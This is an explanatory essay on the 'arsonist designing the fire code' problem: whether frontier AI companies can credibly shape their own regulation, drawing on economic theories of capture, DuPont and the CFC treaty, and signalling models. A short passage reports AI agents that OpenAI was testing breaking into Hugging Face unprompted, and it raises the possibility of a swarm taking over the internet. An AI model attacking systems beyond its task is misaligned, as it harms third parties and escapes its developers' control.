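# Can companies that create a risk credibly regulate it? The "arsonist designing the fire code" problem

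## What does the comparison with an arsonist claim?

"An arsonist designing the fire code" is a figure of speech for a company that creates a danger and then writes the safety rules against it. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually refers to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. In 2026 the heads of these companies warned that their own products could become catastrophically dangerous, and some of them published plans for how governments should regulate the industry. Their proposals are hard to ignore because they know more about the technology than almost anyone else, but they also stand to gain a great deal from rules that suit them, which makes the proposals hard to trust.

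Four terms recur in this debate. A *conflict of interest* exists when a person or body with a duty to judge impartially gains from one particular judgement. *Self-regulation* means that an industry or company writes, checks or enforces the rules that bind it. Under *co-regulation*, it still does some of this work, but a public authority supervises it and can override it. For example, the industry-funded Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. *Regulatory capture* occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public.

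### The argument behind the comparison

Written out as an argument, the charge runs as follows:

1. The company creates the risk.
2. The company profits from creating it.
3. The company bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.
4. Therefore the company should not set the rules that limit the risk.

The comparison depends mostly on the premise that the harm falls on other people. A professional mountaineer also creates a risk and earns money from it, but few people mind if he chooses his own ropes, because he is the one who would fall. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that frontier AI produces externalities so large that a developer might be unable to compensate the people it harmed. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and removes a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that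 would do $500 billion of damage. The measure is worth $5 billion to society. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so the measure is worth only $500 million to its owners, and they save money by skipping it.

Schuett and colleagues also argue that if AI is going to transform society, democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop it. On this view, even a company with perfect incentives would lack the standing to make those decisions alone.

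The conclusion also depends on the premise that somebody else can set the rules better, which is the weakest part of the argument. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They propose that the law at first state broad principles and that developers work out how to meet them, with regulators and third parties watching closely while the government builds up its own expertise.

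The charge rests on an old legal principle that no one should be judge in their own cause. Even an honest judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its lawsuit, because the other party cannot verify her motives and should not have to. Critics of the AI companies can make the same argument without accusing anyone of lying. But a court can nearly always find another judge, whereas a government has far fewer candidates who understand frontier models and have no stake in them.

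A plainer complaint, that companies "grade their own homework", is about companies checking their own compliance rather than writing the rules. An editorial in the Indian newspaper Financial Express (2026) combined the complaints, arguing that AI companies cannot be "racers, rule-makers, and referees" at once.

### Four jobs, four kinds of damage

Regulation involves at least four different jobs: proposing a rule, deciding whether to adopt it, checking compliance and enforcing it. For example, a town might need to limit how many fireworks a company can store in a warehouse at the edge of town.

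If the company only *proposes* a limit, it will probably suggest a high one, say 20 tonnes, and it may not mention hazards that would justify a lower one. But the town council can ask for the reasoning, show it to a fire engineer and settle on 10 tonnes instead. The company's bias does harm only to the extent that the council fails to correct it. The council may even learn something from the proposal, such as that one type of shell is far more dangerous than the rest.

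If the company *decides* the limit, it needs no one else's approval to choose the one that suits it, so the limit is 20 tonnes. The neighbours can at least see the limit and object to it.

*Checking* is different because the damage is hard to see. If the council sets a limit of 10 tonnes but the company does the weighing, the company can report 9 tonnes and the neighbours cannot tell whether the warehouse holds 9 or 30. A strict rule protects nobody in that case and may do harm by reassuring people.

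Now suppose an outside inspector finds 30 tonnes, but the company's own safety committee *enforces* the rule. Everyone knows about the breach, but the committee answers to the owners and has a strong incentive to accept an apology and a promise to comply.

A conflict of interest is therefore easiest to accept when the company only proposes the rules, provided that whoever decides on them is both independent and competent. The need for competence is easy to overlook, but a council without a fire engineer may simply copy the company's draft, which leaves the decision with the company. Outsiders have the least information when they check compliance, and in AI they start with very little. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the systemic risks of frontier development, describes the developers' practices as often highly opaque.

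### Where the comparison misleads

An arsonist wants the fire, but no AI company wants a catastrophe, because it would ruin the company's owners and customers along with everyone else. Arson also has no benefits, so the right rule is a ban, which can be written without an arsonist's advice. AI companies sell something that people find useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. As chief executive of Anthropic, he is not a neutral judge, but even a much smaller benefit would distinguish his business from arson. A closer comparison would be with the maker of an early steam boiler, a useful machine that sometimes exploded. Rules for such a machine have to weigh its uses against its dangers, and its maker has some of the knowledge needed to do that. People who think that nobody should build superhuman AI at all will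 find the comparison with an arsonist more accurate.

The companies also say that others would build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that holding back deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If he is right, a careful developer adds less risk than it seems to, because the proper comparison is with a world in which its rivals carry on without it. But every competitor can make the same claim, and no outsider can test it. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that a company at the front of the field also accelerates it. Even if the claim is wholly true, it bears on whether Anthropic should build AI and gives no reason for Anthropic to write the rules.

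The comparison also misleads because an arsonist would want a weak fire code, while a large company may gain from a strict one if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" and described its requirements as fixed costs that big labs can absorb, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A suspicious reader of a company's proposal therefore has to look for rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too lenient.

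### From voluntary promises to draft laws

The companies themselves have named the risks. Amodei's September list includes loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He wrote it after an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In November, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, if it was far beyond human understanding.

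In 2023 the companies mostly made promises. Leading developers gave the White House voluntary safety commitments that July. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, which are a company's own rules for testing its models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Schuett and colleagues class such efforts as self-regulation. Amodei was also asking for legislation as early as 2023, when he recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to a Senate committee, according to an otherwise hostile article in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. By June 2026 OpenAI had issued a blueprint for the governance of AI, and Amodei was asking for binding regulation like that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a sceptical commentary in the Los Angeles Times, concluded that the industry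 welcomes regulation as long as it designs the rules itself.

The federal government preferred voluntary commitments. Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that industries can "self-regulate", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or founders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a one-page voluntary accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists its four measures: internal controls on each model, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board to see that problems get fixed. Most of the four jobs stay with the companies. They meet regularly to set the standards. An outside auditor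 does some of the checking, but the accord does not specify who picks the auditor or what standard the auditor applies. Each company's own board handles enforcement, and there are no penalties.

Two months later, Amodei published an outline for legislation that included mandatory risk assessments and outside audits, and Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anthropic had also shared a draft bill with Congress. The draft leaked, and the blogger thezvi doubted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was better than no bill, given how much state law it would have displaced. On 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

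### The case against company-made rules

The best-known statement of the charge comes from two people who had tried to make self-regulation work. OpenAI began as a non-profit with the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control and had a mandate to uphold the mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days. Soon afterwards, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) concluded in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society that wants to slow AI down will need government regulation.

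Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who left after Altman's return, make the argument at more length in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They argue that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI, with its unusual structure and stated mission. It did not work, and they conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start building regulation now.

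How much this proves depends on why the structure failed, which the people involved dispute. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. If that is correct, the episode was not a simple contest between safety and profit. Even so, directors with the formal power to remove a chief executive could not make the removal last, which bears directly on whether a company can enforce rules against itself. But the evidence comes from one company in one month, as described by participants. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Toner favours a middle ground between the companies and the state, which would amount to some form of co-regulation rather than outright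 government control.

Dave Karpf (2026) makes this charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, while granting that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. He objects that each of Amodei's proposals happens to benefit Anthropic, which already follows the testing and auditing practices it wants the government to require of everyone, and that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He concludes that letting the industry shape its own regulatory system is a mistake even if its leaders mean well. Karpf also criticizes Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He argues that banks have government supervisors on their premises only because the law requires it. Without such a law, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

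Parts of this argument go further than the evidence Karpf offers. He writes that history shows exactly how industry-made rules turn out, but his main historical example, Andersen, is a failure of checking, which is weak evidence about who should draft a law. He also says Amodei believes the industry should be trusted to regulate itself, although the September essay had already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The argument is stronger as a narrower point about the content of rules. A company that drafts them chooses which of its practices become mandatory for everyone and which questions never come up.

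Some critics would go further and treat a company's consent as a warning sign. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the heads of AI companies will probably object loudly to the right plans. But companies object to bad rules too, and this test would make a sound measure suspect if an executive endorsed it. The campaign group Fight for the Future is more selective in its distrust in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, says that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, but that people should believe it when it calls its technology dangerous.

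The companies reply that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. In Amodei's version of this argument, which he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company shows that safe practices are possible, and others copy them because they compete for the same staff and customers. He says he asked new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had swayed them, and that those employers almost always then took an interest in the practice. The evidence for this hiring effect is Amodei's own recollection, and the effect can spread only practices that job candidates can see. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois similarly said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that safety starts with what the companies do themselves.

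Amodei does not claim that setting an example is enough. By November he was writing that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complies, and he wanted the government to have the power to block the training or release of a model. He and his critics therefore disagree less about who should decide and enforce the rules than the arsonist comparison suggests. They still disagree widely about how much of a law's text legislators should take from Anthropic.

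## How do a company's interests shape the rules it proposes?

A company can sincerely want a safety rule for its whole industry and still want one far weaker than everyone else needs. A calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a company spends s billion dollars on safety, and the expected harm from its product (the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability) is 20e^(−s) billion dollars. With no safety spending, the expected harm is $20 billion, and each additional billion spent removes about 63% of the harm that remains. The next dollar spent on safety therefore prevents $20 of expected harm when $20 billion remains, and $10 when $10 billion remains.

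The public wants the company to keep spending on safety until $1 billion of harm remains, because after that each extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. The company reaches that point when it has spent s = ln 20 (the natural logarithm of 20), or about $3.0 billion.

Now suppose the company bears only a tenth of the harm. The first dollar it spends on safety saves it $2 instead of $20. It would like to stop at s = ln 2, or about $0.7 billion, where the next dollar would save it only a dollar and $10 billion of harm remains.

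Competition lowers the company's safety spending further. A company that spends on safety when its rivals don't may have to charge more than they do or release its products later. If each dollar spent on safety also loses the company a dollar of business, it costs the company two dollars in total. The first dollar then breaks even and every later one loses money, so the company spends nothing and the whole $20 billion of harm remains.

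A rule that binds all the companies equally removes the loss to rivals, and the company then goes back to preferring $0.7 billion. In billions of dollars, the outcomes are:

| | Safety spending | Remaining expected harm | Cost to the company | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Common rule the company prefers | 0.7 | 10 | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Common rule best for the public | 3.0 | 1 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

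The company's executives can truthfully say that they want a rule stricter than their own practice. This rule would save the company $0.3 billion and halve the harm. But it would leave ten times as much harm as the best rule, which the company would oppose because it would cost the company more than having no rule.

Nobody knows the real curve for advanced AI, but the gap between the two rules does not depend on these particular numbers. It exists because the company pays the full cost of safety and bears only part of the harm.

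### Why a company bears only part of the harm

A company's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their shares but not their personal assets. If the company becomes insolvent, the victims bear the rest of the loss. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences in a model much like the calculation above. People or firms are "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court awards against them. For example, an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

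The utility can build a plant it should not build, and it can spend too little on safety once the plant exists. In Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for every accident it causes takes more care the more assets it has, and takes none if its assets are below a certain level. Likewise, in the calculation, a company that bore a twentieth of the harm or less would want no safety rule.

Even a large chemical company with plenty of money can escape liability, because no court can trace one person's skin cancer to one manufacturer's gas. Customer pressure does not make up for this, because the victims are often not customers. A September 2026 column in The New Indian Express cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a third party, in reply to executives who argue that customers will abandon a company whose AI agents misbehave. Managers have reason to fear a catastrophe that would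 kill them too, but their self-interest accounts only for their own lives.

Shavell finds a weakness in each possible remedy. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the full expected harm through its premiums, but if the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, the cover may make it more careless. For example, a utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy has less reason to train its operators well. A minimum level of assets keeps out firms that could not pay for an accident, but it may also keep out some firms that ought to operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds the same drawback in insurance requirements. Direct safety regulation does not depend on a company's ability to pay, but it works only as well as the regulator can design it.

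### Three reasons to ask for regulation

So far, the company has wanted a rule because it reduces the company's own share of the harm without losing the company business to competitors. The company may also want a rule for reasons unrelated to safety.

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state can help an industry in ways the industry cannot help itself, by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer protection from newcomers to a cash subsidy, which would attract newcomers who then share it. The American agency that licensed airlines, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In his account, voters put up with such arrangements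 because they cannot vote on each one and have to leave the details to representatives.

He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. The limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries and where rail journeys were long, since lorries competed with railways mainly on short ones. Both results fit a contest between interest groups over the limits. But the limits were also looser where the roads were better, as they would be if governments only wanted to protect their roads. For four-wheeled lorries, the three factors explained about half the variation between states.

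Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and he did not think the biggest firms always win. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. Later writers have mostly continued to ask his question but reached less sweeping conclusions. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful private interests distort regulation, but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

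Stigler explains why an industry might want protection from outsiders. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why one firm might want a rule that raises costs for its whole industry, including itself. Suppose a market has one dominant firm and many small ones, and a new product standard adds $3 to the cost of each unit for the small firms and $1 for the dominant firm. The small firms cut their output and the price rises. If it rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra dollar on every unit it sells. If it rises by only 50 cents, the dominant firm earns 50 cents less per unit. The strategy therefore pays when the price rises by more than the firm's own average cost does, which is more likely when customers have few alternatives. Unlike a price war, it doesn't have to start with a period of losses, and it can pay even if no rival goes out of business.

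Many safety requirements work differently, because an annual audit or a risk report may cost much the same whatever the size of the company. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the earlier theory had concentrated on costs that vary with output. Take a requirement that costs each company $20 million a year:

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $100 million | $10 billion |
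| Profit before the rule | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of sales | 20% | 0.2% |
| Profit after the rule | −$10 million | $980 million |

The small company closes. If the large one picks up $80 million of its sales and keeps 25 cents of each dollar after direct costs, it recovers its entire $20 million. If a second small rival closes too, the large company profits from the rule. David Sacks had this effect in mind when he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Legislators can prevent much of it by exempting companies below a certain size, although the cost then falls on a growing company just as it becomes a serious competitor.

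Such a rule may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug approval. Companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and large firms can afford the trials far more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman makes a similar point about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make banks safer and led many small banks to leave the business.

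A company that openly asked the government to ruin its competitors would have little success, so it needs allies who support the same rules for public-spirited reasons. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Yandle came to the idea as a government economist in the 1970s. He had expected to teach regulators about the cost of their rules, but found that some regulated companies were afraid he would get the rules removed.

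Yandle's theory can apply even if the two groups never meet and the Baptists are sincere. It gives a reason to look at the details of a rule, because the same moral argument can usually support several versions of a law. A ban on Sunday drinking would satisfy the Baptists at least as well as a ban on Sunday sales, but it would not help the bootleggers. Yandle later called the theory "novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It is harder to apply when one company supplies both the moral argument and the commercial interest, because an outsider cannot then separate the two by seeing who lobbies.

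### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

DuPont replied that the theory was unproven. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses in 1980, DuPont helped found a trade association to oppose the proposal.

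In September 1986, DuPont reversed its position on regulating CFCs. It still denied that they posed any immediate hazard, but concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" and supported an international agreement. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century.

According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified a leading substitute for CFCs, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. But substitutes cost more, and customers would not switch while CFCs were on sale. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy*, finds that DuPont was spending nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s. CFCs were by then a poor business, with too many factories and low profits, and made up only about 2% of the company's sales. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected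 the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were also hard to make, so there would be fewer competitors. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, and refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase because the gas was a small part of the price.

The dates do not quite fit the view that the Protocol was a rule DuPont acquired. By 1980 the company already had low profits on CFCs and a patented process for a substitute, yet it was fighting regulation. By 1986 British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, DuPont's own scientists had calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss, and the company's environmental manager believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, credited the science alone. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the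 science, the politics and the money were all necessary, which seems right, although causes that arrived so close together are difficult to separate.

The terms DuPont wanted are clearer than its reasons for wanting a rule. It favoured a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups pressed for about ten. Like the company in the calculation, it supported a common limit that it had not adopted alone, and it wanted a looser one than the public authorities did. It supported the Protocol only once American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost most because they could not make the new chemicals and the treaty did not oblige anyone to license the technology to them.

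DuPont's judgement of the evidence changed within weeks. In early March 1988 Heckert said that the science did not call for dramatic cuts. An international panel then reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after Heckert's statement, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Yet it was still making some CFCs in 1995, which it said the American government had requested.

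Governments also went further than DuPont had asked when it helped propose the rule. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995, a change DuPont had by then come to support. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, so they did not need a substitute from DuPont.

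The public gained a great deal from the agreement. In 1987 the head of the EPA predicted that it would prevent 3 million cancer deaths in the United States by 2075, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The EPA was arguing for its own proposal, but ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A 2022 assessment expected that, under current policies, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

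### The oil companies and climate policy

Oil companies also came to support action on the problem their products caused, but their support achieved much less. A climate reporter sceptical of the AI companies' proposals wrote in The New Republic in June 2026 that Shell, Saudi Aramco and other producers declared support for an effective climate agreement before the Paris talks of 2015. Many also backed a global carbon tax. But the goals of the Paris agreement were not binding, and nobody had a practical way to impose a worldwide tax.

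Around 2021, a few European producers published fairly plausible plans to shrink their oil and gas business. The article attributes the plans partly to a fear that governments would soon force the companies to shrink it, and partly to the prospect of new business in areas where they had expertise, such as carbon storage. Governments never forced them to, and the companies have since abandoned most of the plans. Throughout, they lobbied against particular laws they disliked.

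This account of the companies' motives comes from an opinion article, and they may have had other reasons for retreating. Still, the contrast with DuPont is what we would expect from their interests. DuPont could give up 2% of its sales and hope to earn more from the replacement, but an oil company that gave up oil would lose most of its business. In 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would lack the favourable economics of the ozone treaty, because the costs would be concentrated and the benefits widely spread. A company loses almost nothing by endorsing a tax that nobody can impose, whereas DuPont had endorsed a limit that governments were about to negotiate and could enforce.

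### What the theories cannot settle

Stigler, Salop and Scheffman, and Yandle all help to explain why a company supports a rule, but none of their theories can show that the rule is bad. Salop and Scheffman measure welfare as customers' gains plus firms' profits, which is reasonable for most products. But this measure leaves out people who neither buy nor sell the product, and a rule against catastrophic accidents is mainly meant to protect those people. An audit requirement that drives out two small competitors and raises prices could also prevent a disaster.

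The theories are also easy to apply too widely. If a company opposes a rule, a critic can say that it is protecting its profits, and if it supports the rule, that it is trying to capture the regulator. An explanation that fits both cases is little help in understanding either. The theories become more useful when someone compares the company's draft with other rules that would reduce the same risk. DuPont's support for a limit on CFCs fitted both its commercial interests and the scientific evidence. Its preference for a transition of 20 or 30 years was much harder to defend, and governments could reject that timetable while keeping the limit.

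## Can a proposal from an interested party still be informative?

Governments accepted DuPont's case for limiting CFCs and rejected its timetable. They had other scientists to consult, but even a government with nobody else to ask can learn something from an expert whose bias it knows, and economists have a simple model of how much it can learn.

### What a biased expert can tell a government

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) describe an expert who knows the facts and sends a message to an uninformed decision-maker, who then acts on it. The expert faces no penalty for lying, and the decision-maker cannot check the message.

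To apply this to safety rules, suppose a government must set a rule on a scale from 0 (the strictest) to 1 (the laxest). Let x be the laxest rule that is still safe. The company knows x, while the government knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The government wants the rule set at x, and the company wants it at x + b, where b is the company's bias. The government knows b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants.

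Suppose b is 0.05. If the government believed any number the company named, a company that knew x was 0.40 would name 0.45. The government would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would then name 0.50, and so on, so the government can never take a precise number at face value. But it can believe vague messages, because a company that wants to exaggerate then has to exaggerate by a lot. With this bias, it can believe at most three:

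| The company asks for | The government concludes that x is | The government sets the rule at |
|---|---|---|
| A strict rule | between 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| A medium rule | between 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| A lax rule | between 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

Suppose a company knows that x is 0.10 and would like a rule at 0.15. If it honestly asks for a strict rule, it gets 0.07, which is 0.08 stricter than it would like. If it asks for a medium rule, it gets 0.30, which is 0.15 too lax even for the company. The strict rule is closer to what it wants, so it tells the truth.

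The bands must get wider towards the lax end. At each cut-off the company must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, and since it leans towards laxity, this requires the laxer message to lead to a rule laxer than it wants. Each band is therefore 4b wider than the one before. If the first band has width w, then N bands have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1, so N bands fit only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. When b is 0.05, at most three bands fit, because the expression is 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four. When b is 0.25, it already equals 1 for two bands, so the government can believe nothing the company says and sets the rule at 0.5 regardless.

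Even three crude messages cut the government's typical error (root mean square) from 0.29 to 0.13. The general theorem covers many other cases. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the theorem's proof but confirmed the result.

A company that leans towards lax rules gives the government the most information when it asks for a strict rule. The government then learns x to within 0.13, compared with 0.53 when the company asks for a lax rule.

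The model also implies that letting this company decide the rules would work better than only letting it propose them. Every rule would be 0.05 too lax, which is a smaller error than 0.13. But the model assumes that a rule that is slightly too lax is no worse than one that is slightly too strict, which is a poor assumption for a technology that might cause a catastrophe. The government would also have to be sure that b was 0.05 and not 0.5.

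### Which way does the company lean?

When a large company gains from a strict rule because its rivals cannot afford to comply, its bias runs the other way. If it wants a rule 0.05 stricter than safety requires, the narrow band moves to the lax end, and a call for strict rules shows only that x is below 0.53. A government that does not know whether a company gains from strict or lax rules cannot treat such a call as an admission against interest.

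A proposal can also work against a company's interests in its strictness but serve them in its design. The company may ask for strict regulation that would cost it money, but choose a form that would cost its competitors more. Its call for strictness is then better evidence than its choice of method.

Companies often have evidence that others can verify, such as test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which experts can lie without penalty from models in which they can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. In the second kind, a regulator can learn from a company's silence. If the regulator assumes the worst about any company that withholds its results, a company with mediocre results will publish them to avoid being mistaken for one with terrible results, and only companies with the worst results will withhold them.

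Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker can learn from a single interested party, provided the decision-maker knows what the party wants and what evidence it might hold. Competition between interested parties can sometimes substitute for that knowledge. If two parties with opposed interests both hold the evidence, each will produce whatever helps its own side, and even a naive decision-maker may end up well informed.

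The AI industry only partly meets these conditions. A start-up that an expensive audit would ruin has a strong incentive to show that a cheaper one would work, so rivals can expose a self-serving proposal. But the large developers all have a reason to stay quiet about a hazard that their models share, since revealing it might bring costly rules on them all. Safety campaigners and others who would gain from the disclosure usually lack the evidence.

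### The dispute over motives

In September 2026, critics argued that AI companies' calls for strict rules showed only that such rules would suit the companies. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Vice President JD Vance said that the companies' begging for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Others suspected that the companies were advertising, because warning that a product could kill everyone implies that it is powerful.

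The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these theories in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which argues that the leaders' warnings are older than their companies. In an October 2013 debate, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would decline, and hoped that AI developers could be made to cooperate. An adviser he hired that year suggested a coalition of AI developers that would eventually coordinate with an international body.

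Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Yann LeCun, the third winner, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried.

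Amodei was already worried in 2013, when he had nothing to sell, so it is unlikely that he invented the danger to help Anthropic. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common among people without a stake, but the figures Alexander quotes do not compare academics with company staff, so they cannot show that the two groups are equally worried. Neither point helps much in judging the details of the 2026 proposals. Amodei's fear in 2013 cannot explain why he prefers one licensing threshold or audit requirement to another, and he had something to sell by the time he chose between them.

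Some people inside the industry answer the charge from personal knowledge. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed a July petition for slower AI development because he agrees with it, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because they would find it disturbing if the signers were sincere. That may be true of some critics, but like their own argument, it is a guess about other people's motives.

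Other critics accept that the executives are sincere but object to their conduct. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He infers that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. There is a longer record on the separate question of whether the companies have kept their earlier safety promises.

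### Costly acts

An act is better evidence of a belief than a statement is if the act would leave anyone without that belief worse off. By this standard, the best evidence in the dispute comes from employees who resigned.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before employees receive their first shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

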